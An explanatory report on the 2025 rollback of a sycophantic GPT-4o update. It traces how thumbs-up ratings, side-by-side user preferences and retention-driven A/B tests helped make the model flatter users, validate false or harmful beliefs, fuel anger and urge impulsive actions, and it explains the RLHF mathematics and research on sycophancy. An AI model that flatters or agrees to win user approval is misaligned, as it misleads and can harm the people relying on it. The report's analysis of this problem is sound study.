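# User approval, retention goals and the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of 2025

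## ChatGPT in early 2025: the product, its training and its measures of success

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirmed that the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as a reward in the model's training. The separate claim that OpenAI chose this version partly because people who tried it came back more often rests mainly on interviews with employees by New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

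### GPT-4o and the business around it

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni". According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a single neural network handled text, images and audio, whereas the older voice mode had chained three models together. GPT-4o matched the company's earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at half the price to outside developers. This efficiency let OpenAI offer the model to free users, while subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model a year later, when VentureBeat published *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

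By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Someone who used GPT-4o in June 2024 and again in April 2025 was talking to noticeably different versions under the same name.

ChatGPT earned its money from subscriptions, though most of the product was free. The Plus plan cost $20 a month and Pro cost $200. In August 2025, VentureBeat also listed a Team plan at $30, along with Enterprise and Edu plans for large organizations and universities. Pro, the newest of these plans, offered unlimited use of GPT-4o and of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* from December 2024.

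Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on Lenny's Podcast in August 2025 that OpenAI introduced subscriptions because the early service kept crashing under demand and the company wanted a way to turn away less serious users. Short of time, he posted a form with four pricing questions on the chat platform Discord, and the responses led to the $20 price. *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's page accompanying the interview, identifies the questions as a Van Westendorp survey, a standard method that asks people at what price a product starts to seem too cheap or too expensive.

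ChatGPT had no advertising in the spring of 2025. Ads came up only later, for instance when OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, discussed them with Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*. A social network that sells advertising gains from every extra minute of use. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power and brings in nothing directly; OpenAI's income depends on whether people start paying and keep paying. Turley made this argument to Rachitsky, and it seems right as far as it goes. But even without a motive to prolong conversations, OpenAI still has one to make people want to come back the next day.

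### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, which predicts how a piece of text will continue. Given "How long should I boil an egg?", a base model may well produce three more cooking questions, since web pages often contain lists of questions. Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into an assistant with a particular manner and set of behaviors. Asked the same question, the assistant would answer seven minutes and might ask how you like the yolk.

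OpenAI said that it first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

The score is the reward signal. Suppose a user asks whether an essay is ready to hand in. A response that points out two errors scores 0.4, and one that calls the essay superb scores 0.9. After many rounds of such scoring, the model will praise more and correct less, whether or not the essays deserve it. Only a signal that measures accuracy would counteract this. OpenAI therefore combines several signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

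Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model using scores based on human judgments. People cannot read and grade every response a model writes in training, so developers usually collect a limited number of human choices, such as which of two explanations of inflation a reader prefers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices. The reward model can then score as many responses as the training needs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a simpler illustration on OpenAI's podcast (2025), in which a user who enjoys a conversation clicks thumbs up and the company trains the model to respond in ways that would draw more such clicks. Chen added that a signal like this can make a model more sycophantic if it is badly balanced against other signals.

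User signals are data from ordinary use, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two responses shown side by side, or whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. A company can use this data as a reward in training or to compare finished models. Evidence of one use is not evidence of the other.

### Tests and usage figures

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test it on a fixed set of prompts without live users. One such evaluation might consist of several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Experienced staff also talk to the new model to judge its manner, a practice informally called a "vibe check". They might notice that it opens every reply with a compliment, which a mathematics test would not reveal.

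The next step is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Suppose one user in a hundred gets the new model while the rest keep the old one, and 62% of the first group return the next day against 60% of the second. If the groups are large, the gap very probably comes from the model, because chance alone decided who got which version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in this way. It ran experiments on a commercial platform, Statsig, and later decided to buy the firm, as OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced. A/B tests are good at showing what people do, but they can't show whether the answers did people any good unless somebody finds a way to measure that too.

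Two usage figures recur in this report. Daily active users, or DAU, is the number of people who use a product on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day or a week. If 100 people open an app on Monday and 60 of them open it again on Tuesday, next-day retention is 60%. If 50 other people also open it on Tuesday, that day's DAU is 110. DAU can therefore grow despite poor retention as long as new users keep arriving, but a product that has already reached much of its potential audience relies increasingly on people coming back. Neither figure measures time spent, so a person who asks one question every morning and leaves after a minute counts as fully retained.

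### Sycophancy and the rule against it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It differs from politeness, since a warm reply can be entirely truthful. Even a curt reply can be sycophantic if the model abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* emphasizes the cause, describing a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval and may exploit quirks in its human raters instead of improving its answers.

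Sycophancy includes more than compliments. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the April update, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI added that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Assuring an angry man that his whole family is against him, for example, is also sycophantic, even though it doesn't compliment him.

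OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. *SpecEval*, a paper that tests how closely models follow such documents, dates the first version to May 2024 and revisions to February and April 2025. The version in force when the update went out, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April, has a passage headed "Don't be sycophantic". In it, OpenAI writes that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all ...". On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question. The assistant may empathize with a user's opinion but should not change its own position merely to agree. When users ask for a critique of their work, it should act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

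The worked examples show the line between warmth and sycophancy more clearly than the rule does. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a fast-food meal in a hotel room, which doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The reply OpenAI approves expresses enjoyment of the poem, suggests a sensory detail and mentions the missing pattern. OpenAI rejects an equally friendly reply because it doesn't mention the pattern. In another example, a user offers a definition of the electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects a reply that calls the definition great and suggests no changes, and another that takes up the user's complaint without offering anything useful. The approved reply calls the definition short and accurate and names what a longer one could add.

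The standard had just become stricter. In the February version, OpenAI still allowed white lies "necessary for being a good conversational partner". The April version forbids them, though the assistant may still answer "how are you?" in the natural way. Both versions rule out telling a user who has cheated on his girlfriend that she is sure to forgive him. Two weeks after the April revision, OpenAI released a model that broke the rule on a large scale. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as an example of the gap between what developers specify and what their models do.

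### How OpenAI came to count its users

OpenAI was a research laboratory when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the team expected to gather data over the holidays and then shut the demo down. Turley had joined the company that summer, after product jobs at the file-storage company Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI has since acquired the firm, which the reporters do not name.

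Researchers resisted the decision. Until then, they had judged a release by whether it impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. Turley, who disagreed with them, recalled their objection as "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" The researchers may have put it better. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had a different concern. She told the same reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. Turley and the product team saw usage as the evidence that the product worked. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

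OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether they return within a day, a week or a month, and takes a return as a sign that the product was useful to them. That inference is reasonable for a spreadsheet program but weaker for a chatbot, because people may return for good answers or because the conversation made them feel admired, and the return rate does not distinguish between the two.

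Turley was blunter about retention in the interview with Rachitsky, saying it "is actually the thing we look at". Rachitsky had heard that about 90% of users were still using ChatGPT after one month and 80% after six. Turley would not confirm the figures but called the real ones exciting. He attributed very roughly a third of the improvement in retention to work on the model itself, including its personality, another third to new capabilities such as web search, and the rest to ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. These remarks show that OpenAI saw a link between a model's personality and whether users came back, but not that it trained models on return rates.

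On 4 August, Turley announced that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March and four times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025). By late November, when Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their account, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

### Timeline, March 2025 to February 2026

- March 2025: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, receives puzzling emails from users about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.
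- Late March 2025: OpenAI releases the GPT-4o version with the reported internal name GG.
- 11 April 2025: OpenAI publishes a revised Model Spec.
- 24–25 April 2025: OpenAI rolls out the next GPT-4o update, reportedly known inside the company as HH.
- 27 April 2025: OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the flattery.
- 28 April 2025: OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version.
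- 29 April 2025: OpenAI publishes its first explanation.
- 2 May 2025: OpenAI publishes a longer account of the failure.
- 4 August 2025: OpenAI sets out what it optimizes ChatGPT for and introduces reminders to take breaks.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- Mid-August 2025: OpenAI makes GPT-4o a standard option again for all paying users, VentureBeat reports.
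- August 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life, sue OpenAI.
- 2 September 2025: OpenAI announces the purchase of Statsig.
- October 2025: Turley declares a "Code Orange" over competition, with a linked goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.
- 16 January 2026: OpenAI extends its low-cost Go plan to every country where ChatGPT is available, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) announces.
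- February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

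## How user ratings became a training reward

### From a click to a changed model

Suppose ChatGPT shows a user two drafts of a cover letter side by side and the user picks the second. The developer stores that choice, along with the prompt and both drafts, as one of many records for training a reward model. The click has no immediate effect on the model behind ChatGPT.

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every response a score, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

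P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

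To find the scores, training minimizes a quantity called the loss, which is large when the reward model predicts people's choices badly:

Loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here y₊ is the response the user picked, y₋ is the one they passed over, and the average is over all stored comparisons. A comparison contributes 0.31 if the reward model scores the picked response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training reduces these errors until the scores roughly reproduce what people chose. The formula has no term for accuracy. If users pick one response because it is well organized and another because it opens with a compliment, both choices raise the scores of similar responses in the same way.

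A thumbs-up is a simpler record because the user judges one response without seeing an alternative. A developer can use such data to train a model that estimates the probability of a positive click. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with heart reactions, as they describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. OpenAI did not explain in its May 2025 account how it converted thumbs ratings into a score.

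The developer then adds the approval score, with its own weight, to the other rewards, and uses the total in reinforcement learning. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started, because a model that chases reward without limit tends to degrade. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what this kind of training produces in the ideal case:

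π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π_new is the probability after training. The number β sets how hard the training pushes toward reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the reward sits in an exponent, small differences in score can produce large differences in behavior. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, one of them scoring 0.1 higher. With β at 20, that answer ends up about seven times as likely as the other.

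### OpenAI's diagnosis

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single model. The adjustments in the April 2025 update included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses, which probably made the shift larger.

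OpenAI stated as fact that the update contained the new reward, but was more cautious about why the update failed. It called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and introduced the claim about the weakened primary signal with "we believe". This caution was reasonable a week after the release. OpenAI published no weights and did not say what the primary signal measured. It also did not report the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the thumbs reward and compare the two. The account therefore establishes that user approval was a reward in training and makes it likely that this reward contributed to the flattery, but does not show how much. OpenAI did not name return visits among the new rewards.

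According to the diagnosis, the new reward may have pushed the model toward agreement directly. It may also have diluted the reward that discouraged agreement, because adding a term to a weighted average reduces the share of all the existing terms.

### How two harmless changes can add up

An invented example shows how changes can pass separate tests and still fail in combination. A user asks whether a business plan is ready to show to investors. A candid answer, which points out that the plan has no sales forecast, scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Let w be the weight on approval and 1 − w the weight on the primary reward. The totals are then:

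Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Flattery and candor score equally when w is 0.375, and above that flattery scores higher. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and the developer is considering two changes, each of which would raise it by 0.1. Either change alone raises w to 0.3, where candor still scores higher, but both together raise it to 0.4, where flattery does.

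| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 60% |

The last column applies the formula from Shapira and colleagues, assuming that these are the only two answers, that they were equally likely at the start and that β is 20. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer is still more likely, so a developer who looks only at the typical answer sees no problem, but flattery has already become almost four times as common. A test that counted flattering answers would have caught each change on its own.

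Other changes can also make the flattering answer score higher, even if the official weights stay the same. The candid answer leads by 0.3 on the primary reward and trails by 0.5 on approval, and the threshold of 0.375 is 0.3 divided by the sum of the two gaps. If fresher training data contained more questions on which the primary reward gave good and bad answers similar scores, the first gap might shrink to 0.2. The flattering answer would then score higher at any approval weight above about 0.29. A memory feature that let the model tailor its praise to the user could also lower the threshold by widening the second gap. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in April 2025, but it is one possible explanation for OpenAI's claim that changes to memory and data mattered alongside the new reward.

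### Side-by-side choices and "LUPO"

OpenAI called the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "additional", and the Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests that user preferences had been shaping GPT-4o for much longer. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, wrote that OpenAI had shifted from evaluations by professionals toward feedback from users' clicks, and that this had helped make the model sycophantic. The longer text of their article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reports that ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO ("local user preference optimization").

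People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. One of them described the approach as training a model to copy users' preferences, after which an algorithm can "max out the score". An anonymous version trained this way did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. OpenAI followed LM Arena closely and had a similar internal measure, the "win rate". After GPT-4o's success, engineers kept using user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

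If training on user signals barely changed science and reasoning scores but won many more votes, voters were responding to something other than better science or reasoning. Flattery is one possible explanation, but clearer layout, a friendlier tone and a better sense of what the person wanted would also win votes without improving a physics score. The Journal's sources did not distinguish between these explanations.

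The Journal's sources were anonymous, so the account of LUPO has weaker support than OpenAI's own statement about thumbs ratings. The two accounts are compatible. The Journal reported that side-by-side choices influenced GPT-4o from its early versions, and OpenAI said that it added thumbs ratings in April 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said the company balances feedback against expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI continued to use the method, and in a late 2025 memo Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals".

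### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward built from millions of choices fails to favor good answers. Engineers could reasonably have hoped that it would favor them, since people generally prefer to be told the truth.

The sycophancy measure uses prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, either outright or through the framing of a question. For a prompt x and response y, let A(x, y) be 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A model's sycophancy is the average of A over these prompts and the model's responses to them. A mistaken answer to a neutral question does not count, because it comes from a lack of knowledge and has nothing to do with the user's opinion.

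For the idealized training described above, the change in the rate of agreement on a given prompt is:

Change = Cov(A(x, y), e^(β·r(x, y))) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, taken here over the responses the starting model would give. Training therefore raises sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses carry more exponential weight on average than its correcting ones. With light training, this happens if agreeing responses earn a higher mean reward than correcting ones. With heavy training, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can raise sycophancy even if correcting responses score better on average.

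The size of the change also depends on how much the starting model's responses vary. If a fraction p of them endorse the belief, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and close to zero when the model nearly always answers the same way. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify if the model consistently gives the correct boiling point of water. It has more to amplify on questions such as whether someone should quit a job, because almost any starting model will produce answers on both sides.

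The reward can come to favor agreement only through comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. They average these log-odds into a single measure of bias. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher mean reward than correcting ones exactly when this measure is positive.

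The reward can favor correction even when raters prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. In another invented example, raters compare ten pairs of responses. In nine pairs, they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.41 each. In the tenth, the agreeing response is so dangerous that they choose it only 1% of the time, which gives log-odds of about −4.6. The average is slightly negative, so the reward favors correction. A mild preference for agreement is therefore more dangerous when no one reacts strongly against the flattering answer.

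To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. The user either suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, or challenged the model's first reply by asking whether it was sure. For each question, the researchers generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, with a slightly larger share when the user challenged the model.

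The researchers then tested whether the reward model's tilt toward agreement predicted behavior. They used best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favored agreement, but fell on the others, where answers also became more truthful. A model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

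Reward models favored correction on most questions, and optimizing for human preferences improved the answers there. This is evidence against the view that such training always produces flattery. But a model that sides with the user on a third of mistaken claims would be a poor adviser. These were trivia questions with known answers, while the April update's worst failures came in personal conversations where mistakes are harder to identify. The theory also assumes an ideal case with unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

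The two parts of the theory apply to GPT-4o in different ways. The covariance result applies to any reward, whether it is built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or from choices between responses. The result about bias in comparisons requires pairs of responses, and is closer to LUPO. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone who makes a mistake in a prompt will tend to reward a response that repeats it. If they are right, this matters a great deal for ChatGPT, where users always rate answers to their own prompts. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement to cancel the increase in sycophancy.

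### What people reward when they choose

A reader can accept this mathematics and still doubt that real raters favor flattery, because agreement is often deserved. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a rater who prefers the response that agrees is rewarding accuracy. Studies that count all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) designed a study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, around this distinction. Their automated grader first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags only responses that fail to challenge a claim that called for correction. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

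Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how validating the preferred and rejected responses were in three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, published by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena holds votes from real users of the site now called LM Arena. Community Alignment gathers choices from annotators in five countries and aims to capture a diversity of values. For each collection, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating than the other and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

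The averages conceal large differences between kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for validation appears where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement. That seems fair for human preference data as a whole, but it is less reassuring about ChatGPT. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena most resembles the side-by-side choices behind LUPO, since its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for validation was strongest when the user's moral or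 interpersonal claim was invalid. It also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. The researchers examined existing choices and did not train a model on them, so it is unclear how much of this preference a trained model would show.

OpenAI defended thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users also know things that an expert grader cannot, such as whether the code ran or whether the cover letter sounded like them. A developer that ignored this feedback would end up with a model that suited its graders but not its users.

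A reward model's training data records which response a user chose, but not why. Even if most of the agreement in that data is deserved, the model may learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Ratings are good evidence when users can check the result, but weak evidence when users ask for a judgment of their own conduct. There is therefore a strong case for using ratings, but not for giving them the same weight in every kind of conversation.

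A training reward can favor sycophancy even when it comes from an automated judge instead of user ratings. Developers increasingly have one model grade another against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make such a judge favor sycophancy, and had a model write rubrics for them without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that stressed each value and with others that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that stressed the values and 36.9% with those that stressed their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing at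 the end. This is a modest effect from deliberately chosen values, and when the researchers tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

### Memory as an aggravating factor

OpenAI listed memory among the April changes. ChatGPT's memory lets the model use facts about the user and summaries of earlier conversations, so it may have information about a person's beliefs before they say anything in the current chat. In May 2025, OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

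In a later study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without material from these conversations. They counted an answer as sycophantic if another model judged that it found no fault with the person asking. A short memory profile of the user raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became more agreeable when it received the conversations themselves.

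Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented users. They gave 14 models a fixed set of 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and in some trials placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. A matching profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI withdrew. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to what they had learned about the user. A long series of unrelated science and coding questions slightly lowered the rate. Placing such questions between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect but did not eliminate it.

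How a system stores its memories may also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that reread the earlier chat, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from a conversation for later use. One plausible reason is that a summary keeps the user's opinion and drops the discussion around it. For example, a summary might include "Thinks his business partner is cheating him" but omit the model's earlier doubts about the evidence.

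These experiments add memory to models that are already trained and measure their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI changed both memory and rewards in the same update, and its account includes no comparison that would separate their effects. Memory can clearly make a model more sycophantic, and in more cases than OpenAI's statement suggested, but how much it contributed to this failure is still unknown.

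## How A/B tests and return rates decided the launch

OpenAI had several chances to stop the sycophantic April update before release. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI described four kinds of check for each new version of GPT-4o: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, vibe checks and small A/B tests. The update raised doubts in the vibe checks but did well in the A/B tests, and OpenAI launched it.

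### Four checks before a launch

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that only the versions with the best scores went on to tests with users. The April update did well, even on the evaluations of behavior, but none of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models that mirror the user and users who rely on a model emotionally, but it had not yet turned their work into tests required before release.

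OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. They mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, though they also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also checked whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It tested for deception and invented facts too, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI gave no separate safety result for the April update, but the Times reporters describe it as one of the versions that scored highest on safety.

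These tests were poorly suited to finding sycophancy. Someone who asks for reassurance about quitting a job has no bad intent, and a reply that cheers them on contains no dangerous information. Whether the reply does harm depends on who is asking and what they do next. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, thought it naive to separate a model's personality from its safety, given the evidence that language models can persuade people of falsehoods. Hullman conceded that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of specific harmful information.

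In the vibe checks, some staff said the April version "felt" slightly off, but their doubts could not block a launch. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The A/B tests, which OpenAI described last, drew on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and "usage patterns". The results suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI did not call this stage blocking either, but gave the results more weight than the testers' concerns. The tests did not detect the flattery because a user who enjoys undeserved praise clicks the same button as one who got a good answer. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

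### The choice of HH

The fullest account of how OpenAI picked this version comes from Times reporters, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI chose a handful to test on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the reporters nor OpenAI said how large that increase was, how many users were in the test or how long it ran.

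HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team had spent years turning a stiff chatbot into a warm one, but one member told the reporters that HH felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss the sycophancy. According to the reporters, OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the team's impressions and released HH anyway.

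This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. If the three employees are right, the team in charge of tone had identified sycophancy by name, apparently before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion was not part of the formal test reports, and OpenAI does mention earlier internal discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o. But the description "slightly off" would still understate what some OpenAI staff knew.

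In each account of the decision, OpenAI had favorable data from users and doubts from its own experts, and it went with the data. OpenAI wrote that it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", but did not say whether those signals included return rates. "Usage patterns" could include next-day return, or could mean something else, such as the number of messages in a conversation.

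The claim about daily return therefore rests on the four employees. It is credible, because several people told it to experienced reporters and OpenAI has said elsewhere that it watches return rates. But the reporters do not say that return rates alone decided the launch. Users also preferred HH's responses, so OpenAI might have chosen it without looking at return rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the Times article, goes further and states that management approved HH "to prioritize engagement metrics". The Times article supports the narrower claim that higher daily return was part of the evidence for HH, and that this evidence outweighed the testers' objections.

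The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Low reposted, suggests that OpenAI followed such figures closely. Internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to daily active users, and employees heard about it in town-hall meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model said that training on user signals had produced a "wow" bump in usage, well beyond a statistically significant one. That person was describing GPT-4o's training in general, so the remark is not evidence about HH's test results.

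### Selection as a weak form of training

Even if return rates had decided the launch, OpenAI would have used them to choose between finished models, not to train a model. Over many releases, choosing models this way may become more like training them on return rates. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a 2025 forum post, compares repeated A/B testing to evolution. If a company releases only the updates that raise retention, changes that keep people coming back will accumulate, whether they make the model more useful or more flattering.

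The post also says that this pressure is weak, because a yes-or-no decision about one update carries a single bit of information, whereas reinforcement learning uses a huge number of scores. According to the post, A/B testing had therefore probably not played a major role in shaping models so far.

Choosing among several candidates exerts more selection pressure than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose five versions vary in how much they flatter, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with return rate. If both are normally distributed, the version with the highest return rate will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. That is a noticeable shift from a single choice, and the next update starts from the winner. But selection can only pick from the versions that training has produced. In April 2025, training had probably already made HH more flattering,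 the thumbs reward was one likely cause, and the A/B test then favored it.

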